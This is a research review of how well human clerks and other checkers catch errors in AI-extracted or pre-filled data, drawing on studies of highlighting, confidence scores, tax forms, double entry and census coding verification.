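In Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline, passing an arithmetic check raises even moderate confidence scores to near certainty. For example, if a value has a 70% chance of being right and only 1% of wrong values would satisfy the sum because misreadings are random, passing the check raises the chance to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01), or 99.6%. If the model had adjusted 20% of the wrong values to fit the sum, the chance would be only about 92%.

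Calder's second invoice is a worse case, because the software changed the delivery charge from 15.00 to 25.00 to fit the subtotal. Suppose the model gave the altered charge a score of 70%, which would send the invoice to a clerk. The rule would then raise the score to nearly 100%. If the other fields also passed, the invoice would skip review and the overcharge would go through. This is an inference from how the rule works, and Gosmar and Zenezini do not report such a case.

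On that invoice, an extraction that passes the arithmetic check must contain an error, because a faithful copy would fail. Jin and colleagues' approach is safer here because arithmetic is only one of its 34 measurements. Another is whether the value appears anywhere on the page, and a delivery charge of 25.00 does not.

### What highlighting does to the other fields

Clerks either never see errors with high scores or see them without a highlight, on an invoice where something else looks doubtful. In the second case, the clerk could still catch the error, but may take the lack of a highlight to mean that the field is correct.

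Programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) made a similar assumption about AI-written code. They expected highlights to work like a spell checker, marking only the problem areas, and struggled with the idea that unmarked code could also be wrong. One pointed out that highlighting cannot mark what the software left out. On an invoice, the omission could be a discount mentioned only in a note.

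*EndoExtract* (2026) describes the task closest to a clerk's, reviewing fields that software has extracted from ultrasound reports. A reviewer at a design workshop said that highlighting the evidence made it unnecessary to check every item and that some sections could be skimmed. The risk that cues and automated checks would create false security and lead to missed errors also came up at the workshop. The reviewer's comment is one person's reaction, with no count of errors, and no published experiment appears to have tested highlighting on invoices.

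Experiments on other tasks show that highlighting can help overall. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people using an AI search tool were significantly more accurate on a question the tool got wrong when colours showed the model's confidence. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations containing 13 planted errors, such as changed numbers and reversed meanings. Those who saw highlights fixed 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those who did not. But the highlights covered most of these errors, so the result is weak evidence about errors that are not highlighted.

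Translators working into Dutch changed about a third less text when they had highlights, and they concentrated their edits in the highlighted passages. Those working into Italian with highlights changed more than twice as much text as colleagues without them. Each condition had only three translators per language, so the difference may not hold more widely.

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, found a clearer shift in attention. They asked 120 people to correct boxes that software had drawn around objects in driving scenes. Half of them saw the boxes coloured from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). The colours led this group to adjust more of the uncertain boxes and fewer of the certain ones. Their results were slightly more accurate and they worked about 7% faster, though the evidence for the speed gain is weaker. Leaving the blue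 boxes alone was mostly sensible, because most were already accurate. The analysis of edits does not show how many badly placed blue boxes people missed.

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, measured that drawback directly. Their 163 participants looked for a T among Ls on a noisy background. One group had no cues. Two other groups sometimes saw a red circle around a letter and knew only that it would not always mark the T.

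| | No circles | Circle marks the T 75% of the time | Circle marks the T 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T, all trials with a T | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Found it when the circle marked it | – | 89% | 84% |
| Found it when the circle marked an L | – | 42% | 62% |

The reliable circles helped overall, but people who had them were much worse at finding a T that wasn't circled. The unreliable circles did not have this drawback, but they did not clearly help overall either. If clerks respond the same way, better confidence scores will help them catch more errors in total but make them more likely to miss an error that isn't highlighted. Searching for a letter is much simpler than checking an invoice, so the size of the effect could be very different.

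A highlight may affect how people judge what they see as well as where they look. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people looking at mammograms were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the computer had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory did not find this effect in all its experiments.

Highlighting more fields would draw the clerk's attention to more of the high-confidence errors, but people may stop responding to the highlights. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 36 people corrected speech transcripts as the audio played. They fixed slightly under half the errors whether they saw no highlights, a few or many. With about 4% of words highlighted, they were more likely to change a highlighted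 error than an unhighlighted one. With 13% to 21% highlighted, there was no significant difference, and several participants said they had begun to ignore the highlights.

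## How often people catch a wrong value that is already filled in

In the experiment closest to invoice review, online workers caught about two-thirds of the wrong values they checked. In one experiment with pre-filled tax returns, students changed about 93% of the wrong amounts. In another, about a third of the taxpayers whose pre-filled amount was too high left it alone and lost money. None of these studies tested AP clerks, and the tax experiments are further from a clerk's work because taxpayers can gain from leaving some errors in place.

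### Checking an AI's figures against a table

Beck and colleagues recruited their 2,784 participants, all US residents, through Prolific, a website where people do online tasks for pay. The participants read three screens of instructions, saw two examples, and then checked ten values against emissions tables. A typical one read "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". (Scopes are categories of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity.)

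There was no AI. The researchers chose the values themselves so that they could control the errors, which they modelled on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. They also varied three things at random, giving eight groups:

- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants who marked a value as incorrect either had to type the correct one or did not.
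- Participants either could or could not win a bonus for accuracy.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Everyone saw the same seven, in random order, and four of the values were wrong.

| Error in the emissions value | Detection rate | A similar error on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% | A total of 4,800.00 recorded as 4,300.00 |
| A real value from the wrong cell, for another year or scope | About 77% | A due date taken from the footer |
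| A value that breaks a rule about what to report | 31% | Cartons coded to warehouse supplies when company policy puts them under packaging materials |

Beck and colleagues treated a wrong year and a wrong scope as separate kinds of error, which makes four kinds for four wrong values, so each kind seems to have appeared in only one scored table. The overall detection rate is 67% with the four kinds weighted equally. Many people checked each table, so the rates are precise for those tables, but an altered digit in a different table could have been much easier or harder to catch.

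Values from the wrong cell were only slightly harder to catch than altered digits. The question named the year and the scope, and the table had labelled rows and columns, so participants knew where the right value should be. The error in Calder's due date could be harder to catch, because the invoice has no grid to show that "20 April" belongs to something else.

Another table suggests that participants misunderstood the rules, even though a summary was at the bottom of every screen, and that this explains the 31% better than deference to the AI does. In BlackBerry's report, the proposed value was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Recognising that it was right required knowing about two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. If people had trusted the AI whenever they were unsure, most would have accepted this value too. An experienced clerk who knows the company's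 account codes should do better than 31% on coding errors, but a new one might not.

The BlackBerry table also distorts the overcorrection rate. Average accuracy across the seven tables was about 67%, so given the detection rates above, participants must have accepted the other two correct values about 90% of the time. The overcorrection rate on ordinary correct values was therefore probably near 10%.

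Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each table after the first three. Gosmar and Zenezini's reviewers took about 45 seconds per document. At that pace, a clerk would spend less time on all eight of Calder's fields than these participants spent on one number, although an invoice total is usually easier to find than an emissions figure.

It is unclear how much it would help reviewers to take more time. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between total time and accuracy. But when they divided participants into four groups by speed and controlled for other characteristics, the slower participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms.

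### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes

Whether the first three values were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how people judged the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either had firm views about AI already or judged each table afresh. The initial run of correct values was also very short. Participants who began with three right values then met four wrong ones among the next seven, so 40% of the values they saw were wrong, compared with 70% for those who began with three wrong values. Neither group had anything like a clerk's experience of software that is right for weeks at a time.

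The £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy either. It was worth about 7.5 pence per participant on average, on top of £1.95 for the task. It may have been too small to matter, or people may already have been doing their best.

Attitudes to AI were more clearly associated with performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

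Sceptical people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read, so this does not show that making clerks more sceptical would help. The advantage in accuracy also depends on how many values are wrong, and here 57% of the scored values were. If 3% were wrong, a small rise in false alarms could reduce accuracy more than a large rise in detection improved it.

The high share of errors probably also raised the detection rate above what it would be on invoices, because people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. The format probably raised it too, since participants were asked about one value at a time, whereas a clerk sees many fields together and may have a highlight on only one of them. On the other hand, clerks know their suppliers and documents, while the participants were new to emissions reports. Some of the tables were also hard by design, because the researchers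 had picked them partly by how much earlier non-expert readers disagreed about them.

Because of these differences, 67% is at best a rough guide to the share of errors that clerks catch. It also doesn't measure automation bias, because the experiment had no unaided group for comparison. Nor did the experiment include an error like Calder's new bank account, which clerks cannot catch by checking the extracted data against the invoice.

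### Tax returns with wrong amounts already filled in

Tax authorities in many countries now send out returns already filled in with data from employers and banks. Taxpayers, like the clerks, must check the amounts and correct any that are wrong. But a taxpayer who leaves an income figure too low pays less tax, so accepting that error may be dishonest rather than careless. A figure that is too high raises the tax, so anyone who accepts it has probably missed the error, trusted the form over other evidence, or decided that correcting it was not worth the trouble.

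Clerks gain nothing from the company's errors, so the better guide to their behavior is how often taxpayers correct amounts that are too high. But clerks don't lose their own money either, so they may have less reason to look closely than a taxpayer who is about to overpay.

Müller (2019), in *Experimental Studies on Tax Compliance Behavior*, gives the full results of a laboratory experiment in Cologne, which Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch published as *Less cheating?* (2021). The 213 participants, mostly students, earned money by solving number puzzles in six rounds. They wrote down their earnings after each round and then declared the six amounts on a tax return. The tax rate was 25%, the chance of an audit was 30%, and anyone caught had to pay twice the tax they had evaded. Evading a euro of tax therefore brought a 70% chance of gaining a euro and a 30% chance of losing one, an average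 gain of 40 cents.

One group got a blank return, and another got one with every amount filled in correctly. In the other two groups, three of the six amounts were right and three were wrong, either all too low or all too high. Each error was a random size, up to 100% of the true amount. Participants were instructed to check the amounts and could press a button to see what they had really earned.

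| What participants did | Right amounts | Amounts too low | Amounts too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the amount unchanged | 64% to 70% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Lowered it | 24% to 34% | 26.8% | 92.1% |
| Raised it | 3% to 6% | 66.8% | 1.1% |

Participants clearly acted in their own interest, lowering many of the correct amounts and more than a quarter of those that were already too low. But they rarely left a wrong amount unchanged, whether it was too high or too low. They knew their true earnings before they saw the form, which is a big advantage over a clerk who has to find the right value on the invoice.

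The table suggests that participants changed most of the amounts that were too low by 50% or less. About half the errors were that small, so even if every unchanged amount was among them, participants kept only about one in eight of these amounts. Müller concludes that people kept amounts that were only slightly too low, because the average change for these errors was close to zero. More likely, honest participants raised these amounts a little while others cut them sharply, and the changes cancelled out in the average.

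In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (2017), Fonseca and Grimshaw found that people accepted wrong amounts much more often. They had 554 working adults in the UK complete an online tax return for a fictitious taxpayer, using a written profile of that person's income and expenses. Like clerks, the participants had to check a form against someone else's document.

The profile listed two amounts of self-employment income, 25,200 and 27,100 in the experiment's currency, for a total of 52,300. For one group, the form already contained 77,500 because the imaginary tax authority had counted 25,200 twice. The screen listed the three amounts that made up this total, so participants could see that 25,200 appeared twice.

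In that group, 35 people (40%) declared too much and overpaid. Of these, 28 (about 32% of the whole group) had left the wrong amount unchanged. This cost each of them about £5 at the experiment's tax and exchange rates, compared with average earnings of about £30. An earlier version of the study, *Does Using Behavioural Prompts in Pre-Populated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2015), reports that only 3.5% of people in the other six groups, one of which had a blank form, declared too much.

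The wrong amount therefore raised the share of people who overpaid by about 36 percentage points. Greed cannot explain this increase. The comparison is close to the one missing from Beck and colleagues' experiment, but it measures the effect of a filled-in value, not of automation specifically. The amount came from a tax authority, and some participants may have assumed that the authority knew better than the profile.

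Completion times suggest that many people did not look closely. Those who left the high amount unchanged and overpaid finished in an average of 139 seconds, about as fast as honest participants whose forms were correct. The seven who changed the amount but still overpaid took 274 seconds.

Another group received an amount that was too low, 25,200, because the authority had missed one of the two incomes. Just over 30% left it unchanged, about the same share as for the amount that was too high. The direction of the error also made little difference in the Cologne experiment. If self-interest were the main reason for leaving a wrong amount unchanged, people should have left the low amounts much more often than the high ones.

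Some of the under-declaring was deliberate. In the UK experiment, 43 people declared too little after receiving a form with the low amount already filled in. Only 15 of them left that amount unchanged and filled in everything else honestly. The other 28 changed it to another wrong amount or evaded tax elsewhere on the form.

The difference between about 7% left unchanged in Cologne and about a third in the UK probably has several causes. The Cologne students were checking their own earnings, one number at a time, with notes in front of them. The UK participants worked online instead of in a laboratory and had to add two incomes from a stranger's profile. A clerk checking a supplier's invoice is more like the UK participants, although most invoice fields need no addition.

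### Items missing from the form

Pre-filled forms can also lead people to overlook what is missing. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* (Doxey, Lawson and Stinson, 2021) reports two online experiments based on a US Senate proposal for pre-filled returns. When the return left out income the government had no record of, such as cash tips, compliance was lower than among people who completed their own returns. When it included an estimate of that income, compliance was higher. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Decision Reference Points*, an earlier conference paper on the same question, reports a similar pattern among 297 experienced taxpayers.

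Leaving out tips saves tax, so those results mix inattention with self-interest. Actual tax returns from Finland separate the two better. Fonseca and Grimshaw report that Kotakorpi and Laamanen found taxpayers with partly pre-filled returns were more likely to report the items on the form and less likely to claim deductions missing from it. An unclaimed deduction costs the taxpayer money, so inattention or a wish to avoid effort is a better explanation than dishonesty.

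In the same way, a clerk could find every extracted value correct and still pay too much because the software missed a discount.

### The effort of correcting a value

On most review screens, accepting a value takes less work than correcting it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by requiring some participants to type the correct value whenever they marked one wrong. They expected the extra work to discourage corrections, because survey respondents often learn to give whichever answer avoids a follow-up question.

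Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer values. In the 2025 preprint's unadjusted comparison, they missed more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers found no change in accuracy.

In the abstract of the version that *Harvard Data Science Review* published in April 2026, Beck and colleagues give a more negative picture. They report that the requirement led to fewer corrections and more accepted errors, but they don't mention false alarms or accuracy. The requirement made people less willing to flag anything but no worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

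False alarms probably fell by at least as much as missed errors rose. A gain of two percentage points over seven values is 0.14 of a value per person. Since participants also missed more errors, the whole gain must have come from the three correct values, where false alarms must have fallen by about five percentage points or more. This is possibly because anyone who doubted a correct value had to find a better one to type, and there wasn't one. Some of the improvement may have come from the BlackBerry table, where most people rejected a correct value.

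Accuracy gives false alarms and missed errors equal weight, but a company would not. Suppose that clerks review 1,000 fields, 30 of them wrong, and that requiring a typed correction lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate by five percentage points. There would be 48.5 fewer false alarms and 1.5 more missed errors, so accuracy would rise by 4.7 points. If each false alarm costs 0.50 to resolve, the requirement would save 24.25. If the fields are reference numbers and each missed error costs 10.00, the extra missed errors would cost 15.00, so the requirement would be worthwhile. If they are bank accounts and each missed error costs 5,000.00, the extra missed errors would cost 7,500.00, far more than the saving.

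Someone has to enter the right value when the extracted one is wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest giving that job to someone other than the reviewer who judges whether the value is right. The reviewer would then not have to type a correction after rejecting a value, but the company would have to pay for a second person to open the invoice.

Fonseca and Grimshaw found that people corrected a wrong value less often when doing so took extra clicks. In one version of their tax form pre-filled with an income that was too low, participants had to tick a box to unlock the amount and tick it again to confirm the new one. The share who kept the wrong amount rose from just over 30% without the box to almost 50% with it, according to the 2015 version of the study. Participants also saved tax by leaving the amount alone, and the lock may have made it look more official. The effect could be smaller on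 clerks, who have no tax to save.

Fonseca and Grimshaw also tested a warning that most people in the taxpayer's position declared more than 40,000 and that lower amounts were more likely to lead to an audit. When everyone saw it, it had almost no effect on whether people corrected the low amount. When it appeared only after someone entered less than 40,000, the share of correct entries in that field rose by 20 percentage points. The warning worked partly as a threat, so a message that only pointed out an unusual value might have less effect.

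Asking people to confirm each amount improved compliance only when the return overstated the tax due, in a separate experiment reported in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* (Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues, 2020). Participants with an understated bill had a reason to confirm it even if they noticed the error. Clerks have no such reason, so the result for overstated bills is more relevant to them. However, clerks who confirm hundreds of fields a day may start to do so without looking.

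Some invoice fields take much more effort to correct than others. Correcting Calder's due date is quick, but calling the supplier about the new bank account takes far more effort than either experiment required, and a missed error in the bank account field could cost the most.

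## The limits of checking records by eye

People miss many errors even when they check records that other people typed. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, found that operators at a Japanese kidney transplant registry caught about 60% of a colleague's typing errors when they compared the records by reading them aloud. So a clerk who misses a third of the software's errors may just find the comparison hard, rather than trust the software too much.

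Most of the evidence on ordinary checking comes from students, clinical data staff and government coders. Comparing a typed value with a paper form is similar to comparing an extracted field with an invoice, while choosing a code for an industry or a cause of death is more like choosing an account code.

### Comparing by eye and typing again

Kimberly Barchard, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and her colleagues ran several experiments in which students checked typed data against paper sheets. *Check It* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) describes the first of these to compare three checking methods. The researchers gave 38 students 20 sheets with 34 entries each. The 680 entries were already in Excel, and the researchers had planted errors among them to see how many the students would catch.

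Some students did visual checking, comparing the screen with the paper records. Others did double entry, in which they typed all the data again and the computer highlighted any cell where the two versions differed. In the third group, the study administrator read the paper records aloud while the student followed on the screen.

Visual checking left an average of 12.42 errors, reading aloud 1.14 and double entry 0.47. The paper's abstract reports that visual checking left roughly 14 times as many errors, but the ratio is about 26 against double entry and 11 against reading aloud. The figure of 14 may come from comparing visual checking with the average of the other two methods.

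None of these ratios is very reliable. Only 12 students checked visually, and the spread of scores differed so much between groups that the researchers compared ranks instead of averages. A few careless students could account for much of the 12.42. The paper also doesn't report how many errors the researchers seeded, so readers can't calculate a detection rate.

Barchard and Pace (2011) found an even larger gap in *Preventing human error*. They had 195 students type 30 data sheets using double entry, visual checking or no check. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. But the students were checking their own typing, whereas an AP clerk checks values that software produced.

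The gap was much smaller when 101 students checked 520 entries that someone else had typed. Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015), in *Double Entry*, reported these results:

| Method | Errors left, compared with double entry | Extra time that double entry took |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud alone | 2 times as many | 34% |
| Visual checking | 2.4 times as many | 45% |
| Reading aloud with a partner | 4.7 times as many | 60% |

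Reading aloud with a partner did nearly as well as double entry in the 2011 experiment but worst of all in this one. Only double entry's advantage is consistent. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports that this advantage was significant and substantial in the largest experiment, which had 412 students. Visual checking clearly leaves more errors than double entry, but whether it leaves twice as many or 26 times as many seems to depend on the students and the sheets.

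Spending longer on checking did not reliably improve accuracy. *Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016) found a correlation of only 0.14 between time and accuracy among 154 students, which was not statistically significant. The slowest students were very accurate and the least accurate spent little time, but many students corrected every error, which left little room for a correlation. The analysis also pooled all the checking methods. Since double entry is both slower and more accurate, even this weak correlation could partly reflect the method rather than the students' care.

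### Why typing a value forces a person to read

Suppose Calder's printed total is 4,800.00 and the software has recorded 4,300.00. A clerk who checks by eye starts with a recorded number that already looks complete. The printed total has the same length, first digit and zeros, so a clerk who only glances at it sees most of what they expect. To catch the error, the clerk has to compare the second digit on the page with the second digit on the screen. Once the field is accepted, it looks the same whether or not anyone read the invoice.

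A clerk who has to fill an empty box must first read a total somewhere on the page. The computer then compares the clerk's entry with the software's value, and does this as well on the thousandth field as on the first. This works only if the clerk can't see the software's value, because otherwise the easiest way to fill the box is to copy it.

Typing a value forces the clerk to read the invoice, but the clerk may read the wrong part of it. If the clerk also takes Calder's due date from the footer and types 20 April, the typed date will match the extracted one and the error will look confirmed.

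People also make mistakes when they type. In *Unreliable numbers*, Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015) estimate from their laboratory work that people enter about 3.5% of numbers wrongly without noticing. Suppose a clerk with that error rate retypes 1,000 fields, 30 of which the software got wrong. The clerk will mistype about 34 of the 970 fields the software got right, so roughly half the mismatches between the typed and extracted values will be the clerk's own slips.

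Someone then has to decide which of the two values is right. In the largest student experiment, Barchard and colleagues found that whenever double-entry participants left an error, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper. Sometimes this introduced a new error. For example, a clerk who mistypes Calder's purchase order number as 7761 might change the software's correct 7716 to match, without looking at the invoice again. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches.

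### Working records

The Japanese registry study is a better baseline than the student experiments because the errors were real and the operators were doing their normal kind of work. Two operators typed 560 patient forms with 104,720 fields in total and made 358 errors, or about one in every 290 fields. Kawado and colleagues then compared two ways of finding the errors. An operator either typed the data again or read the typed data aloud while another operator compared it with the original form.

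| Errors caught | Checked by a different operator | Checked by the same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Typing again | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

Typing the records again took 74.8 hours in total, and reading them aloud took 57.9. Both methods were much less effective when the operator who entered the data also checked it, probably because someone who misreads a doctor's handwriting once is likely to misread it the same way again. Asking one extraction model the same question five times has the same weakness.

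A clerk reviewing software's output did not enter the data and so counts as a different "operator", which makes 59.5% the closest figure in the table to ordinary invoice review. It could be too high or too low for that task. Reading aloud makes it harder to skip a field, which a clerk working alone can easily do. But comparing a spoken value with a printed one could be harder than comparing two printed numbers, and reading aloud did worse than visual checking in Maxim and colleagues' experiment.

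Many more studies report how many errors remain in a finished database, but not how many the checkers caught. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008.

| How the data got into the database | Share of fields with an error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person found the value in a medical record | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% |
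| Software scanned a form | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% |
| A person typed a form once | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% |
| Two people typed a form independently | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% |

The largest difference is between copying a value from a structured form and finding it in a medical record. A form has one labelled place for each answer, but someone reading a medical record has to decide which of several dates or measurements is the right one, much as an invoice reader has to choose between the payment terms and the footer. An invoice is shorter and more regular than a medical record, so the error rate for typing invoices by hand probably lies between 0.29% and 6.57%. If each invoice has eight fields and errors are independent, about 2% of invoices would contain an error at the lower rate and about 42% at the higher one.

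Most of the studies in this analysis reported an error rate without comparing methods under the same conditions. Teams that type everything twice may also be more careful in other ways, so the table doesn't show that a second typing alone halves the errors. The scanning results are too old to describe current extraction software.

Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, compared data-entry methods on the same questionnaires from 200 hip-replacement patients in Denmark. On about 21,600 check-box fields, typing once produced eight errors, while double entry and scanning produced one each. The scanning software sent 20% of the handwritten numbers to a person because it could not read them with enough certainty, and three errors still remained among the 99 answers. Typing once left two errors and double entry one, but with so few answers these differences could easily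 be due to chance.

Paulsen and colleagues went back to the paper only when the methods disagreed. If every method had produced the same wrong value, they would have counted it as correct.

### Starting from someone else's answer

Statistical agencies have long faced a problem like the clerk's. Their coders assign category numbers to written answers, such as a description of someone's job, and other coders check the results. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways to check. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the first coder's number and decides whether it is right. In independent verification, the verifier codes the item without seeing that number, and a rule such as a majority vote settles any differences. Ordinary review of extracted invoice data is dependent verification, with software as the first coder.

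Statistics Sweden tested dependent verification on records from the 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders worked separately on a sample of the records, and their majority answer counted as correct. In one part of the sample, verification reduced errors in a simple item, each person's relationship to the head of the household, from 19 to 9, or by 53%. For industry, which had a three-digit code, it reduced errors from 80 to 53, or by only 34%.

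True performance may have been somewhat better, because some items had more than one defensible code and the study counted any departure from the majority as an error. But the agency's rule of thumb was that verifiers leave about half the wrong codes unchanged. Verification in that census cost more than 20% as much as the original coding.

In *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, Harris and French (1980) found a higher detection rate in the United States. Coders at the National Center for Health Statistics assigned numbers to the medical conditions on death certificates. For the study, ten of the better coders verified samples from 30 batches with the first coder's work in front of them. Experts who could not see that work supplied the true codes.

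The verifiers caught 811 of 1,180 errors, or 69%. Participants in the emissions-table experiment, where the values supposedly came from an AI, caught about the same share, two-thirds. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the verifiers' result shows that people can miss about a third of errors without deferring to a machine.

The verifiers also flagged 357 correct codes, an overcorrection rate of just over 1% but nearly a third of everything they flagged. These false alarms almost exactly offset the errors they missed, so their estimate of the first coders' error rate was 4.24%, close to the best estimate of 4.27%. An AP department that only counted its clerks' corrections could likewise get the number of errors right but be wrong about which entries contained them.

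Harris and French also came close to testing how seeing an earlier answer affects the checker. Six experts, the best people available, each coded some batches independently and others with access to two earlier coders' work. After the researchers removed the experts' mistaken error findings, the first coders' measured error rate was 4.27% when the experts worked independently and 3.60% when they could see the earlier codes. Seeing those codes therefore seems to have made the experts miss about 16% of the errors.

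The experts listed alternative codes about equally often in both conditions (394 and 404 times). Harris and French therefore doubted that seeing other people's work had made the experts aware of more acceptable codes, which would have justified charging fewer errors. Access to the earlier codes may also have reduced the experts' own errors. Their error rate was 0.56% with access and 1.26% without it, although the scoring favoured them when they had access. If the same is true of invoices, a filled-in value could save a clerk from some typing slips while making the software's errors harder to see.

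Missed errors also make a bad batch look acceptable. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* gives the example of a batch with 14% of its codes wrong. Under one sampling plan, the agency would accept that batch 5% of the time if the verifier caught every error in the sample, but 71% of the time if the verifier missed half of them. Harris also reports that dependent verification works better for simple items such as age and sex than for medical codes. By that reasoning, a clerk should do better on an invoice total than on an account code.

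Independent verification is more reliable but not perfect. When three death-certificate coders agreed, an expert chose the same code 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, the expert sided with them just under 80% of the time. Two coders can miss the same instruction and outvote a third who read it.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Finding a wrong formula in a spreadsheet is harder than finding a wrong due date, because there is no printed answer to compare the formula with. Dennis Galletta and colleagues gave accountants and business students spreadsheets with seeded errors, and both groups missed many of them. Raymond Panko later had students inspect a spreadsheet alone and then in groups of three. The groups caught more errors but still missed some.

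These experiments are a useful guide to the parts of AP work that need judgement, such as deciding whether an account code makes sense or a tax treatment is right. They are much less useful for predicting whether a clerk will notice that 4,300.00 should be 4,800.00.

### When errors are rare

Lyberg points out that if verifiers catch half of all errors regardless of who made them, an agency should assign its best coders to the original coding and its weaker ones to verification. Verification would then reduce a first coder's error rate from 20% to 10%, or from 10% to 5%. The same reasoning favours buying better extraction software over training better reviewers, but it assumes that reviewers still catch half the errors when errors are rarer.

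In a 2005 study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one than when half of them did. Searchers who almost never find a target seem to give up sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one.

Later experiments produced conflicting evidence about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses came from pressing a key too quickly rather than failing to see the target. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that allowing corrections did not remove the effect in a harder search that resembled baggage screening.

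Checking an invoice differs from both tasks because the clerk knows what to look for. Every invoice has a total, and comparing it with the screen takes a fixed number of steps. The rarity of errors seems more likely to affect whether the clerk makes the comparison at all, because reading the next total in full feels like wasted effort if the last 200 were right.

The record-checking studies don't show how much the rarity of errors would affect the share that checkers catch. In the Japanese registry, a different operator still caught 60% of errors by reading aloud when only one field in 290 was wrong. In the Swedish census, verification removed a larger share of errors from an item with 1.6% of codes wrong than from industry, which had 14.6% wrong, presumably because the first item was much easier. Neither study varied the error rate while keeping the task the same, which a test of rarity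 requires.

Even a large effect would not make better software a bad purchase. Suppose a company's software improves from 30 wrong fields per 1,000 to 5, and its clerks become so used to correct values that their detection rate falls from 60% to 40%. They would miss 3 errors per 1,000 fields, compared with 12 before.

### Attention and time pressure

People can also pay less attention to monitoring automation when it is reliable. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. Those whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

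The single-task result suggests that people can monitor reliable automation quite well if they have nothing else to do, but AP clerks also answer suppliers' calls and chase missing purchase orders. The Las Vegas students, by contrast, checked clean, legible sheets in a single 90-minute session without distractions. An engine gauge also differs from an invoice field because its reading changes while the operator is looking elsewhere, whereas the invoice stays on the screen until the clerk accepts it.

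Pay and deadlines can also encourage verifiers to agree with the existing record. In 1973, the death-certificate coders could earn large cash awards for above-average volume. Verifiers had to retype only the records they changed, and hardly anyone reviewed their work, so the quickest way to earn more was to agree with the first coder. The coding error rate measured by dependent verification that year was 2.5%. The next year, with virtually the same staff and instructions, the rate measured by independent verification was 3.2%.

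The verifiers who caught 69% of errors in Harris and French's study had no such volume targets, and they knew researchers would examine their work. In earlier studies of dependent verification, verifiers missed 30% to 70% of errors, depending on how difficult the coding was. Harris and French doubted that an agency could reproduce their study's conditions in daily work without losing the savings that made dependent verification attractive. They did not test pay or time pressure separately, but a company that ranks its clerks by invoices completed per hour gives them much the same reason to accept what is on the screen.

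## Who defers to the software and who does not

Experienced accountants seem to step in more often than junior ones when software is unsure which account code to use. It is less clear whether they catch more of its errors, because the field studies recorded what people did with a suggestion but mostly did not record whether the suggestion was right. Several experiments did measure errors, but their participants were managers, teachers, law students and tutors. The managers, about half of whom worked in finance, are the most similar to AP clerks.

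### Accountants and suggested account codes

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants in late 2024 and early 2025. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The software in their study suggested a category for each transaction and attached a confidence score. Choosing that category is much like choosing an account code for Calder's cartons.

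Senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions it had marked as uncertain, according to Murray (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*. However, CFO Dive quotes the researchers as writing that less experienced accountants may rely on the AI when its confidence is low or, conversely, underuse its suggestions. MIT Sloan adds that accountants in general tended to follow the software even when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction, so the senior accountants probably deferred too, though less than the rest.

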